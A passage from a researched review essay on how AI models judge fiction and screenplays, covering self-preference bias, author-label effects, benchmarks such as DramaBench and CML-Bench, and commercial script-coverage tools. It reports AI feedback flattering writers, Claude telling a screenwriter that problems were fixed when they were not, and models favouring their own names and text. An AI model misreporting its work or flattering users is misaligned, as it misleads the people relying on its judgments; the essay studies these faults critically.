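The AI stories probably were better on some dimensions. The human writers in the two main studies were Reddit users and paid survey participants, and a current model can easily write more smoothly than many of them. In the August 2026 study, readers' average ratings favoured the AI stories on every dimension except surprise, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance. The AI judge preferred the AI stories for their detail, as the readers did.

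Translation complicates the comparison. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, which could have hidden the writers' voices. This makes it hard to interpret the readers' preference for the AI stories on authenticity.

But even if the AI stories were better on average, that wouldn't justify the judge's grades. Five models wrote the stories from 100 different prompts, and the readers rated their originality near the middle of the scale, so the stories can't all have deserved the highest possible mark.

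Another possibility is that the judges apply the wrong meaning of "creative". *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) asked models at different stages of training which of two stories was more creative. Every judge that had gone through post-training failed a basic check that the base models passed. One version of Zephyr, an open model, chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A grade for creativity may therefore measure something quite unlike literary merit. Asking about other qualities wouldn't have solved the problem in the August study, however, because Llama also gave every AI story full marks for fluency, effectiveness and value.

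### Do lay readers make the same mistake?

Lay readers also prefer AI stories, but less strongly than AI judges do. In the 60-model study, lay readers rated the AI stories about 1.2 points higher, while AI judges rated them 1.85 points higher. In the August 2026 study, the average lead was 0.14 among lay readers and 0.40 among AI judges. The AI judges therefore overrated AI stories even by lay readers' standards.

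Lay readers can also see a fault in a story that they enjoy. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Human raters who did not know which stories were which found GPT-4o's more kitschy, even when they liked them better. Kitschy here roughly means relying on easy, familiar emotion. How much a reader likes a story and how they criticize it are therefore separate pieces of information, and a judge that gives nearly every story full marks does not provide either one.

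### Do newer judges still do it?

The August 2026 study can't answer this question, because its judge was much older than the models whose stories it graded. Tutone and colleagues say they could not test whether proprietary models such as GPT-5 share the preference.

One anecdote comes from the 2026 Unslop contest for AI-written fiction. A literary blogger, in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, found the results "not slop" but "not especially good", and noted that ChatGPT rated them very highly. The blogger had only begun to read the stories and doesn't say what instructions ChatGPT was given or which version it was. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who wrote up the contest, was a little warmer and thought the best entries might be worth rereading after careful editing.

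More systematic evidence comes from academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote sections of research papers, then compared them with the published human-written sections. The judges saw each pair in both orders and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The test treats the published section as the better one, which may not always be true.

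In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts read literature reviews by people and by models, and ranked the human drafts first. But a Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Elo ratings turn wins and losses into a score, and on the usual scale a gap that wide means the judge would almost never choose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2.

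These results may not carry over to fiction, because a literature review has to be clear and complete, while a story can succeed by being strange. Models also differ. OpenAI's o3 preferred the acclaimed authors about two thirds of the time, while GPT-4o almost always preferred the imitations. A new model's age and general ability can't show whether it overrates AI-written stories, so its judgments of fiction still need to be compared with those of expert readers.

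## How well do AI systems judge screenplays?

The stories in those studies were short and written to be read as finished works. A feature screenplay is about a hundred pages long and is a plan for a film that a director and actors have yet to make. The film industry also has an established way of judging scripts, which gives an AI judge a professional standard to meet.

### Script coverage

Agencies, production companies and competitions pay readers to assess scripts. The reader's report, called *script coverage*, summarises the story, comments on its strengths and weaknesses, and usually ends with a verdict of "pass" (reject), "consider" or "recommend". A former Hollywood assistant writes in No Film School's *I Got My Black List Script Rated By AI* that a fast reader can finish a full report in a few hours.

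RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025) reports that the talent agency WME already uses a program called ScriptSense to sort submissions. It also suggests that script readers may have the most vulnerable job in film development, because AI is good at summarising. A producer writing for The Ankler finds AI most valuable in script coverage.

A tool can summarize a screenplay accurately and still misjudge its quality. According to Script Magazine's *The Case of The Incredible Shrinking Story Department…*, experienced readers examine a screenplay's structure as well as how its dialogue sounds, and some of them have read over ten thousand screenplays.

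### What a script demands of a judge

A script can contain only what an audience will see and hear. *Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who feels regret. A novelist can write that he "was consumed by regret", but a screenwriter has to give the actor something to do, so the man stares at a cracked photograph with his jaw tight, then slowly closes his eyes. The judge has to imagine the performance and decide whether the regret will come across.

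Dialogue is often indirect in the same way. A couple arguing about the washing-up may really be arguing about whether to separate. Screenwriters call this unspoken meaning *subtext*, and they criticize a line that states a feeling outright as "on the nose". A judge that rewards clear and relevant answers could easily rate an on-the-nose line higher than a better line that relies on subtext.

Their length also makes screenplays hard to judge. A lie told on page 10 may matter only on page 95, so a reader who sees only one good scene can't tell whether the whole script is coherent. Yet most tests of AI judges use single scenes or short extracts.

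The film researcher Stephen Follows worked with ScreenCraft to study what professional readers reward in screenplays. He analysed 12,309 unproduced feature scripts submitted to competitions or for script reports. The readers had given each script an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as plot, characterisation and voice.

The readers' priorities depended on the genre. Catharsis (emotional release) mattered most in family films, and plot mattered most in action films. Happier scripts scored worse in almost every genre but better in comedy. Scores fell steeply for scripts shorter than about 90 pages or longer than about 130. Scripts with more than fifteen flashbacks also scored worse. Voiceover, which some people in the industry dislike, made no difference. More swearing went with higher scores, except in the scripts with the most swearing.

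These are correlations, so adding swear words to a weak script won't improve it. Some of the patterns may also reflect the writer's habits more than the script. For instance, writers who finished close to a competition deadline scored worse, perhaps because they had no time to revise.

The genre differences mean that a judge who applies the same criteria to every script will misjudge some of them. The findings on length, flashbacks and swearing suggest that a tool could agree with professional readers to some extent without following the story, because a simple program can measure all three.

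### Labels instead of grades

The most detailed test of an AI judge on scripts is *DramaBench* (Ma, Huang and Lin, 2025). It gave eight models roughly the first half of each of 1,103 short drama scripts and had each model write the second half. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.6, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3-Max. This produced 8,824 continuations to evaluate, and the test doesn't ask the judge to grade them.

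Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-Max label small pieces of each continuation, then used formulas to turn the labels into scores. They did this to avoid known faults of AI grading, such as a bias towards longer texts and inconsistent use of criteria. To measure narrative efficiency, for example, Qwen3-Max divided the action into *beats* (single story events) and labelled each one as driving the plot, static, or repeating something already known. The score is the share of beats that drive the plot, so a continuation with 4 such beats out of 12 gets 33%. A writer who disputes that score can check the labels behind it, which isn't possible when an AI only gives a grade such as 7 out of 10.

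DramaBench evaluates scripts on six dimensions. An ordinary program checks the format, and Qwen3-Max labels the scripts on the other five. Human experts also annotated 188 of the scripts for comparison with the model's labels. The table gives the agreement as a correlation (r) or kappa.

| Dimension | What the program or model looks for | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Format standards | Lines that break screenplay conventions | Not compared |
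| Narrative efficiency | Beats that advance the plot | r = 0.07 |
| Character consistency | Lines that are out of character | r = −0.04 |
| Emotional depth | A change in the protagonist's emotion during a scene | kappa = 0.53 |
| Logic consistency | Contradictions of facts from the first half | r = 0.48 |
| Conflict handling | Whether the main conflict grows, turns, pauses, ends or disappears | kappa = 0.42 |

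Qwen3-Max agreed moderately with people on emotion, logic and conflict, but showed no detectable agreement with them on narrative efficiency or character consistency. It was fairly good at noticing contradictions, such as a patient being in surgery at the end of the first half and waking up in her own bedroom at the start of the second.

Part of the reason may be that the scores on those two dimensions hardly varied. Qwen3-Max labelled fewer than 1% of lines as out of character, and 87% of the continuations had no such line. When almost every script gets the same score, the correlation can be close to zero even if the judge and the experts agree about most of them. But the scores still aren't useful to a script editor who wants to find the few scripts in which a character suddenly sounds like someone else, because the model didn't flag the ones that people did.

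The labels also depend on a particular idea of drama. DramaBench's example of a static action is a character lighting a cigarette. In one continuation that scored badly, 8 of the 12 beats counted as static, including those in which a woman wipes away her tears and embraces each of her brothers. An actor could make either moment the most important in the scene. The conflict score is similarly slanted. It gives 2 points for making the conflict worse, 0 for resolving it and −5 for dropping it. This suits a serial, in which each episode should leave viewers wanting the next, better than a feature film, which has to end.

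### The labeller was also a contestant

Qwen3-Max labelled its own continuations as well as those of the other models. It came first on emotional depth, with an emotional change in 92.8% of its continuations, just ahead of GLM-4.6 at 91.3%. Its labels placed it sixth on narrative efficiency and seventh on conflict, so it didn't favour itself on every measure. But a slight bias towards its own writing could explain a lead of 1.5 percentage points. Labels from an unrelated model would help to show whether it does.

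GPT-5.2 had the best average rank and came first on narrative efficiency, character consistency and logic. Qwen3-Max didn't agree with people on the first two, but GPT-5.2 still leads without them. On emotion, logic and conflict alone, its average rank is 2.3, compared with 4.3 for the next-best models.

A short companion paper, *I Can't Believe LLMs Still Can't Write Drama*, cites the failed dimensions as evidence that AI judging "fails for creative writing". That conclusion is too broad, because three of the five comparisons showed moderate agreement. *DramaBench* overstates the same agreement by calling it "substantial". The experts checked the labels rather than grading the scripts, so neither paper shows that people would prefer the continuations with higher scores.

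The scripts were also short, averaging 113 lines, or about three pages by DramaBench's measure of 250 tokens (words or word fragments) per page. Characters have few chances to act inconsistently in a script that short, and the judge has little to keep track of.

### Models as judges of generated scripts

An earlier paper, *HoLLMwood* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used an AI judge more directly. In its system, one model drafts a story as the writer, gives notes on the characters and outline as the editor, and improvises each character's lines as the actors. GPT-4 then compared extracts of about 1,500 words from the resulting scripts with extracts from scripts produced by two simpler methods. When GPT-4 had written both versions, it preferred HoLLMwood's in 83% of comparisons with the first method and 79% with the second. The paper reports no human judgments.

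GPT-4 wrote both scripts in each pair, so a preference for its own text can't explain these results. But GPT-4 also wrote the editor's notes, and as a judge it is likely to prefer a script revised to follow them. The win rate may show only that GPT-4 has the same preferences when it edits as when it judges.

An example from the paper shows why a screenwriter's opinion would have helped. Without the acting stage, a character asks, "What does it want, Dr. Nemo?" With it, the line begins, "Iris, I need to understand what this entity wants", followed by an explanation that they can't fight the entity without knowing its endgame. Zhu and colleagues call the second version more vivid. Many script editors would cut it back to the first, because it states a motive the actor could convey by asking the question urgently.

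Using a judge that isn't one of the models being tested doesn't solve every problem. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (Cao, Yang and Wang, 2026) compared second halves of 53 Chinese films written by GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek-Reasoner as the judge. GPT-5.2 averaged 44.8 out of 100 for what the paper calls overall quality, and Qwen-Max averaged 25.7. But DeepSeek-Reasoner had scored how similar each continuation was to the real film. That would have penalized a brilliant new ending and favored a model that remembered the plot of a classic such as *Farewell My Concubine*.

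### CML-Bench and its human raters

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the measurement more objective with CML-Bench, a set of nine metrics for dialogue, character and plot. They used a language model to summarize extracts of 15 to 20 scenes from 100 highly rated films, then had eleven models write a script from each summary. Two other models, Qwen QwQ 32B and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, extracted features from the scripts for the metrics. Two of the eleven models that wrote scripts were also Qwen models, but neither was QwQ 32B.

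Several of the metrics measure how similar neighbouring parts of a script are. One compares the subject of each line of dialogue with that of the next. If a wife asks her husband where he was last night and he asks what's for dinner, the exchange would probably lose points, although his evasion tells the audience a lot. Another metric rewards characters whose emotions stay steady from one line to the next, while DramaBench gives credit when a character's emotion changes during a scene. A gradual change could score well on both, but a sudden, justified outburst would raise a script's score on DramaBench and lower it on the other benchmark.

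With a basic prompt, the AI scripts scored far below the films. OpenAI's o3-mini got zero on seven of the nine metrics. Zheng and colleagues explain that many of the zeros came from formatting problems, because the software couldn't find the scenes or the dialogue in the model's output. When they gave the models detailed instructions and an example of the format, o3-mini's score for continuity of dialogue rose from 0 to 0.89, slightly above the films' 0.85.

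Ten people with experience of assessing narratives then rated extracts based on five of the films from 0 to 5. Across the films and all the AI versions, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with CML-Bench's scores. Most of that correlation comes from the large gap between scripts written with the basic prompt and scripts written with the detailed instructions. For the eleven instructed models alone, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.26. CML-Bench can therefore distinguish a poor or badly formatted script from a competent one, but it is much less able to rank competent scripts.

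The raters also preferred the instructed AI scripts to the films. They gave the films 3.00 for dialogue and 2.66 for character, and every instructed model scored higher on both. One possible reason is that the AI scripts were self-contained, since each model worked only from a summary of the extract. The film extracts came from longer stories, so the raters may have missed what earlier scenes had set up.

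Gemini 2.5 Pro also mistook a joke for a plotting error. The paper illustrates poor plotting with a scene from *Dumb and Dumberer* in which one adult character says that his mother is the tooth fairy and the other is impressed. Gemini gave the scene 0 for plot, on the grounds that adults were treating a childhood myth as fact. The scene may well be bad, but the joke is that the characters are idiots, so their faulty logic is not a fault in the writing.

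### Scenes scored by screenwriters

Lei and colleagues took 32 scenes from four Chinese television series and had each model write a version of each scene from an outline, the story so far and profiles of the characters. More than 20 experienced television screenwriters then scored every version without knowing who had written it.

| Who wrote the scene | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Professional screenwriters | 9.75 |
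| Lei and colleagues' system | 8.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.69 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 3.43 |

On this scale, a scene that scores 6 or 7 is acceptable, meaning that it does its dramatic job despite minor faults. An 8 is good, a 9 or 10 is excellent, and an 11 or 12 is ready to use. On average, the screenwriters rated the scenes by Gemini and Claude acceptable, but almost three points below the professional ones.

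The researchers' system narrowed the gap by dividing the work between two models. A Qwen model with extra training on novels and screenplays first wrote the scene as prose, limited to things an audience could see or hear. A second model then turned the prose into a script. The screenwriters recorded fewer mistakes in character development and pacing in the system's scenes than in Gemini's.

The comparison may favour the human writers. Their scenes came from finished scripts of broadcast series, which had probably gone through several rounds of editing, and some of the screenwriters judging the scenes may have recognised them. The models are also from 2025. This study still provides the strongest evidence on script quality of the group, because it used many professional judges, an absolute scale and identical instructions for every model.

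This result is the opposite of the CML-Bench ratings, in which people preferred AI scripts to famous films. The tasks and languages also differed, so the raters' training can't fully explain the disagreement. But it resembles the split between expert and lay readers of short fiction.

### Does the judge already know the film?

Another test is to have AI judge films whose reputations are settled. In *Automatically Reviewing Movie Plots with LLMs*, Kaplan, Shmilovici and Last (2026) had language models with no special training for the task score film synopses on qualities such as character, conflict, originality and logic. The scores separated Oscar-winning screenplays from winners of the Golden Raspberries, mock awards for the worst films of the year, by a statistically significant margin.

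The scores may reflect the films' reputations, however, because the models' training text almost certainly included reviews and lists of award winners. Hiding the titles wouldn't rule this out. A synopsis in which a New York policeman fights armed thieves in a Los Angeles skyscraper at Christmas identifies *Die Hard* without naming it, and a model could give the plot a high score based on what critics wrote about the film.

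Even without that problem, the test would be easy. It compares some of the most admired scripts with some of the most ridiculed films, while a script reader mostly chooses among scripts of middling quality. A synopsis also leaves out the dialogue and most of the structure. Unproduced screenplays with professional scores, like those Follows analysed, would make a much better test, because no one has reviewed them in public.

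### "Christy" beats "Sinners"

In April 2026, TheWrap tested Quilty, a new AI tool that analyses scripts for $49.99 each. Its journalists submitted the screenplays of four released films. "Christy", a boxing drama that cost $15 million to make and took $2.3 million at the box office, got the highest score.

| Film | Quilty score | Quilty's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Christy" | 71 | Conditional green light |
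| "Barbie" | 70 | Conditional green light |
| "Sinners" | 69 | Conditional green light |
| "Die Hard" | 63 | Needs further development |

The scoring method helps explain the result. Quilty's score combines the story with commercial prospects, cultural resonance and how easy the film would be to make, so it isn't a grade for the writing alone. "Sinners", a period horror film with a large budget, got only 50 for production. "Barbie" got 76 for its story but 57 for commercial viability, although the finished film grossed $1.44 billion. Quilty also assumed that all four films would come out in 2027 or 2028, which put a thriller from 1988 at a disadvantage.

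A failure at the box office doesn't prove that a script is weak. TheWrap chose the films without any strict method, and the top three scores were only two points apart, so repeated runs would be needed to show that their order is meaningful. One of Quilty's founders said that the tool removes identifying information so that a film's reviews and takings can't influence the score. The results are consistent with that, since a tool that relied on a film's reputation probably wouldn't have put "Christy" first.

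Quilty's written comments are stronger evidence of poor judgment than its scores. A section headed "Brutally Honest Review" described the Oscar-winning screenplay for "Sinners" as a "Tarantino wannabe" with "clunky dialogue". TheWrap's executive editor, Adam Chitwood, thought the tool had mistaken the script's specificity for bad dialogue. The journalists found Quilty more useful on budgets and practical production problems.

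### Flattery and useful notes

Other services err towards praise. In No Film School's *AI Says My Screenplay is Better Than 'Silence of the Lambs'*, a screenwriter describes paying $10 for AI coverage that rated his script above that film and "Schindler's List". Human coverage services had also liked the script, so some of the praise may have been fair. He wrote the script himself, so a preference for machine-written text can't explain the rating. The service may give every script high ratings.

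A systematic comparison of paid services with professional readers would be better evidence than either story. Hollywood script readers who feared AI would replace them set up a test of whether they or AI give better feedback, but RightsTech's notice of the test doesn't include the result.

In *A.I. editorial feedback is getting better. But should you use it?*, the editor and novelist Nathan Bransford (2026) describes a much better experience. He wrote a screenplay in six weeks with feedback from Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether AI threatened his job. He had expected little but found the notes clear, quick and sophisticated. Claude helped him when he was stuck and kept track of what each character would be doing at a given point in a complicated story.

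His account fits the test results fairly well. Keeping track of characters and facts resembles DramaBench's logic dimension, on which the AI labels agreed moderately with people. Notes can also be useful without a reliable grade. If three of a model's ten suggestions are good, an experienced writer can use those and ignore the rest, but a producer who relies on a single wrong verdict may reject a good script.

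Bransford also had decades of experience. Claude's notes became useful only after he explained the style he wanted, and he warns that AI feedback tends to push writing towards the average. He thought the greatest danger was that Claude told him problems were fixed when he knew they weren't. A less experienced writer might have believed it and stopped revising. In Bransford's case, Claude was better at finding faults than at recognising whether a new draft had fixed them.

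### Do models overrate their own screenplays?

None of these studies had both a model and screenwriters grade a screenplay the model wrote. HoLLMwood comes closest, but GPT-4 only chose between scripts that GPT-4 had written, and there were no human verdicts to compare its choices with. In DramaBench, Qwen3-Max labelled its own work but didn't grade it. The claim that AI judges overrate AI writing is therefore supported by measurements for short fiction, but only by inference for scripts.

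The inference is reasonable because the same models judge both kinds of writing. But the evidence from scripts is mixed. One service rated an unproduced script above "Schindler's List", and another harshly criticized an Oscar winner. A tool's instructions may affect its judgments as much as its underlying model does, and a request for brutal honesty could produce harsh criticism that is no more accurate than flattery.

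Lei and colleagues have half of the data needed to test whether AI models overrate their own scenes. More than 20 screenwriters have scored scenes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on a scale with a clear pass mark. If each model graded the same scenes on the same scale, its scores for its own scenes could be compared with the screenwriters' scores. Grades from several unrelated models would show whether each model rates its own scenes higher than other models do.

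## Do models favour their own text or machine text in general?

Having a different model grade a story can help if models favour their own text, but not if they all favour the same kind of prose. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model might overrate its own stories.

### Four explanations

One possible explanation is *self-recognition*, where a model recognises its own text and rates it higher for that reason. If so, the model should favour only its own text, and most strongly when it can identify that text. Other models shouldn't share this preference.

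Another possible explanation is *predictability*. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which it assigned a high probability, and it may score text higher for being predictable. If so, it should score its own text no higher than equally predictable text by a person or another model.

Models may also have a *shared taste*, because they are trained on similar material in similar ways. If so, every judge should favour the same texts by about the same margin, whoever wrote them.

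Finally, the model's text may simply be better. Human readers who don't know the author should then prefer it too.

These explanations can overlap. For example, if the same phrases are predictable to different models, that predictability would produce a shared taste. Only human readers can show whether a shared taste is a bias, because AI judges would also agree about a text that really was better.

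### The case for self-recognition

The best-known evidence for self-recognition comes from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise articles. Each model then compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one. In a separate test, it was asked to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models tended to favour their own.

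The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

The main objection is that the experiment didn't hold quality constant. If GPT-4 wrote the better summary, it was right to choose it. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their preferences for their own added up to more than 100%. On some articles both models must have preferred their own summary, and they can't both have been right. So there was some bias, though this doesn't show how much.

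Later studies have tried to remove the effect of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's grades for its own answers with grades from three other models. According to Żatuchin, who surveys this research, rewriting both answers in one style cut the measured self-preference by a third to a half, which suggests that much of it comes from style. But because the reference grades also come from language models, the method can't detect a taste that all the models share.

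*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' own writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then graded the 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them.

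Kimi K2.6 graded its own sets of story ideas 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also graded Kimi's sets highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar grades, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. This suggests that current models don't automatically favour their own story ideas, but they could still favour their own prose, which the study didn't test.

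### Do judges reward predictable writing?

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is low for text the model predicts well. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested its influence on models' judgements of chatbot answers that people had already compared.

One test of self-preference compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Some of those disagreements may have been between answers of similar quality, since people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs.

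Wataoka and colleagues then examined six open models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not they had written the answers themselves, as the predictability explanation implies. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

More recent evidence suggests predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. Within that group, judges still favoured their own outputs on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference), but on medical questions the ratio was only 1.03. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

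*Is the Judge Its Twin* is the most direct test for fiction. It examines whether the training that makes a model's stories more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. If so, a model that learned to write more originally might get lower grades for it.

The study followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to finished assistant. At each stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. A base model from the other family then measured how surprising each story's words were. Compared with stories by their own family's base model, stories by the trained models were 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

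The models changed far less as judges. At each training stage, the model chose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other model family. Training didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they differed in more than predictability. Because no judge read its own family's stories, the experiment didn't test self-preference.

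The researchers next tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. When they asked a Zephyr model for an improbable story, it wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, but the stories were no less predictable than its usual work. Making its word choices more random made the stories less predictable, but some were incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, and then someone asks why the river is missing from the map.

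The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that prefers predictable stories may therefore sometimes be right. Testing for a bias would require good but unpredictable stories, perhaps by human authors.

### Separating the writer from the judge

To separate self-preference from a shared preference for machine text, researchers need several models that both write and judge. In an invented example, models X and Y each write a set of texts, and both models compare each set with human text. The table shows how often each judge prefers the machine text.

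| Text | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Written by X | 80% | 78% |
| Written by Y | 62% | 64% |

Judges X and Y both choose X's text more often than Y's, judge X by 18 points and judge Y by 14. Because judge Y shares the preference, judge X's 18-point gap doesn't show strong self-preference.

When the two models judge their own text, the figures are 80% and 64%, an average of 72%. When they judge each other's text, the figures are 78% and 62%, an average of 70%, which is only 2 percentage points lower.

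Żatuchin made the same calculation in the reanalysis of product, paper and film descriptions. The data came from an experiment by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, who described it in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and later expanded it so that five models both wrote and judged. They borrowed the design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. The models had to choose, for example, which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review.

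Żatuchin rebuilt the three five-by-five tables from 21,828 valid choices, then compared the diagonal cells with the others.

| Material | Model's text wins: own judge | Model's text wins: other judges | Own-model premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points |

The combined premium was 0.019, or 1.9 points. To test for chance, Żatuchin rearranged which judge counted as the author of which texts in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so the result could easily be due to chance. The upper bound on the premium was about 4 points. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3.

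The judges' shared preference for machine text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. For abstracts, quality may explain part of the preference, because human judges in the 2024 version of the experiment also chose GPT-4's abstracts over the originals, by 167 choices to 88. Those judges were research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues describe this comparison as preliminary.

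Żatuchin's analysis also shows that a single judge's results can be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than other judges chose them. But on 72% of those pairs, it picked the same position when the order was swapped. When Żatuchin counted only pairs on which a judge chose the same description in both orders, Llama favoured its own text about 2 points more than the other judges did.

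The judges chose products, papers and films rather than grading fiction or any other prose. Żatuchin declares an interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so whether those systems share one taste matters to its business. The counts he used are public, so others can check his calculations.

The closest evidence that models share a taste for AI-written fiction comes from Tutone and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured AI stories it hadn't written. They used only one judge, so the study can't show whether other models would agree or whether each model would favour its own stories even more.

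### What happens when the judge knows the author

The judges in all these comparisons saw no author labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested the effect of labels using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched the intended style.

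The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. In a second experiment, in which 14 models both wrote and judged the text, the shift was 25.8 points. The models still preferred text labelled as human when the labels were the neutral "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI version was labelled "written by an award-winning AI".

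The models' reasons changed with the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version for its "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the text was correctly labelled, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI-written.

Labels even affected judgments about a rule that anyone could check. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI writing and 64% when it was labelled as human writing. People were less likely to choose it when it had the human label.

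Models can mark down text labelled as AI-written and still prefer AI prose when it is unlabelled, because the label and the prose influence their judgment separately. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have learned to associate the words "AI-generated" with criticism because the two often appear together in their training text.

The science fiction exercise shows both effects. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 trials. They chose it in 18 of 39 when the labels were correct, and in 33 of 39 when the label said a person had written it. But across all 30 exercises, they showed little or no preference for AI text when there were no labels, so the experiment doesn't show that they generally prefer it. The evidence for a general preference comes from Llama's grades for stories and the choices between product descriptions.

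Judges grade work higher when it is labelled as their own, the opposite of the effect of an "AI" label. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described sets of story ingredients either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average grade by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher grades under it. Compared with their grades for unlabelled sets, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher grades to sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower grades to sets labelled as another model's.

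This doesn't contradict the Queneau results, because Haverals and Martin compared a human label with an AI label, while both labels used by Chae and colleagues implied that an AI had made the selection.

Models also favour their own names. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two model names beside each word. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly matched the good words with their own names and the bad words with a rival's.

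GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's API, which gives the model no information about its identity. The preference returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini.

The assigned identity also affected GPT-4o's ratings of job candidates. As ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 on a 7-point scale to a candidate who praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. As Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who praised Gemini. Lehr and colleagues didn't ask the models to judge writing, but their results suggest that putting a model's name on a story could affect the story's grade.

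If a chatbot writes a story and the user asks it to grade the story in the same conversation, the earlier messages also show who wrote it. Pasting the story into a new conversation without naming the author removes that cue.

### Using a second model as critic

Using a different model as the judge removes a model's bias towards its own text, but not any bias the two models share. In the invented example, replacing judge X with judge Y lowers the win rate of X's text from 80% to 78%. If people would choose that text only half the time, its win rate under the new judge is still 28 percentage points too high.

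A different judge may not be stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own text down in the comparison of 20 models, so another judge might grade its stories higher.

A critic from the same company as the writer model may share some of this bias. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies in which judges favoured text by related models. One found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points across four open model families. The other, which used clinical questions, found 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. Żatuchin found no advantage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a single pair of models is a weak test. A critic from another developer is therefore safer.

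Adding more AI judges doesn't remove a taste they all share. Telling the critic that an AI wrote the draft doesn't help either, because it will probably lower the grade for good and bad drafts alike.

A better check is to mix the model's drafts with human stories that expert readers have graded. If two unrelated critics both rank the drafts above human stories that experts preferred, a third will probably do the same.

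## What do AI judges mistake for good writing?

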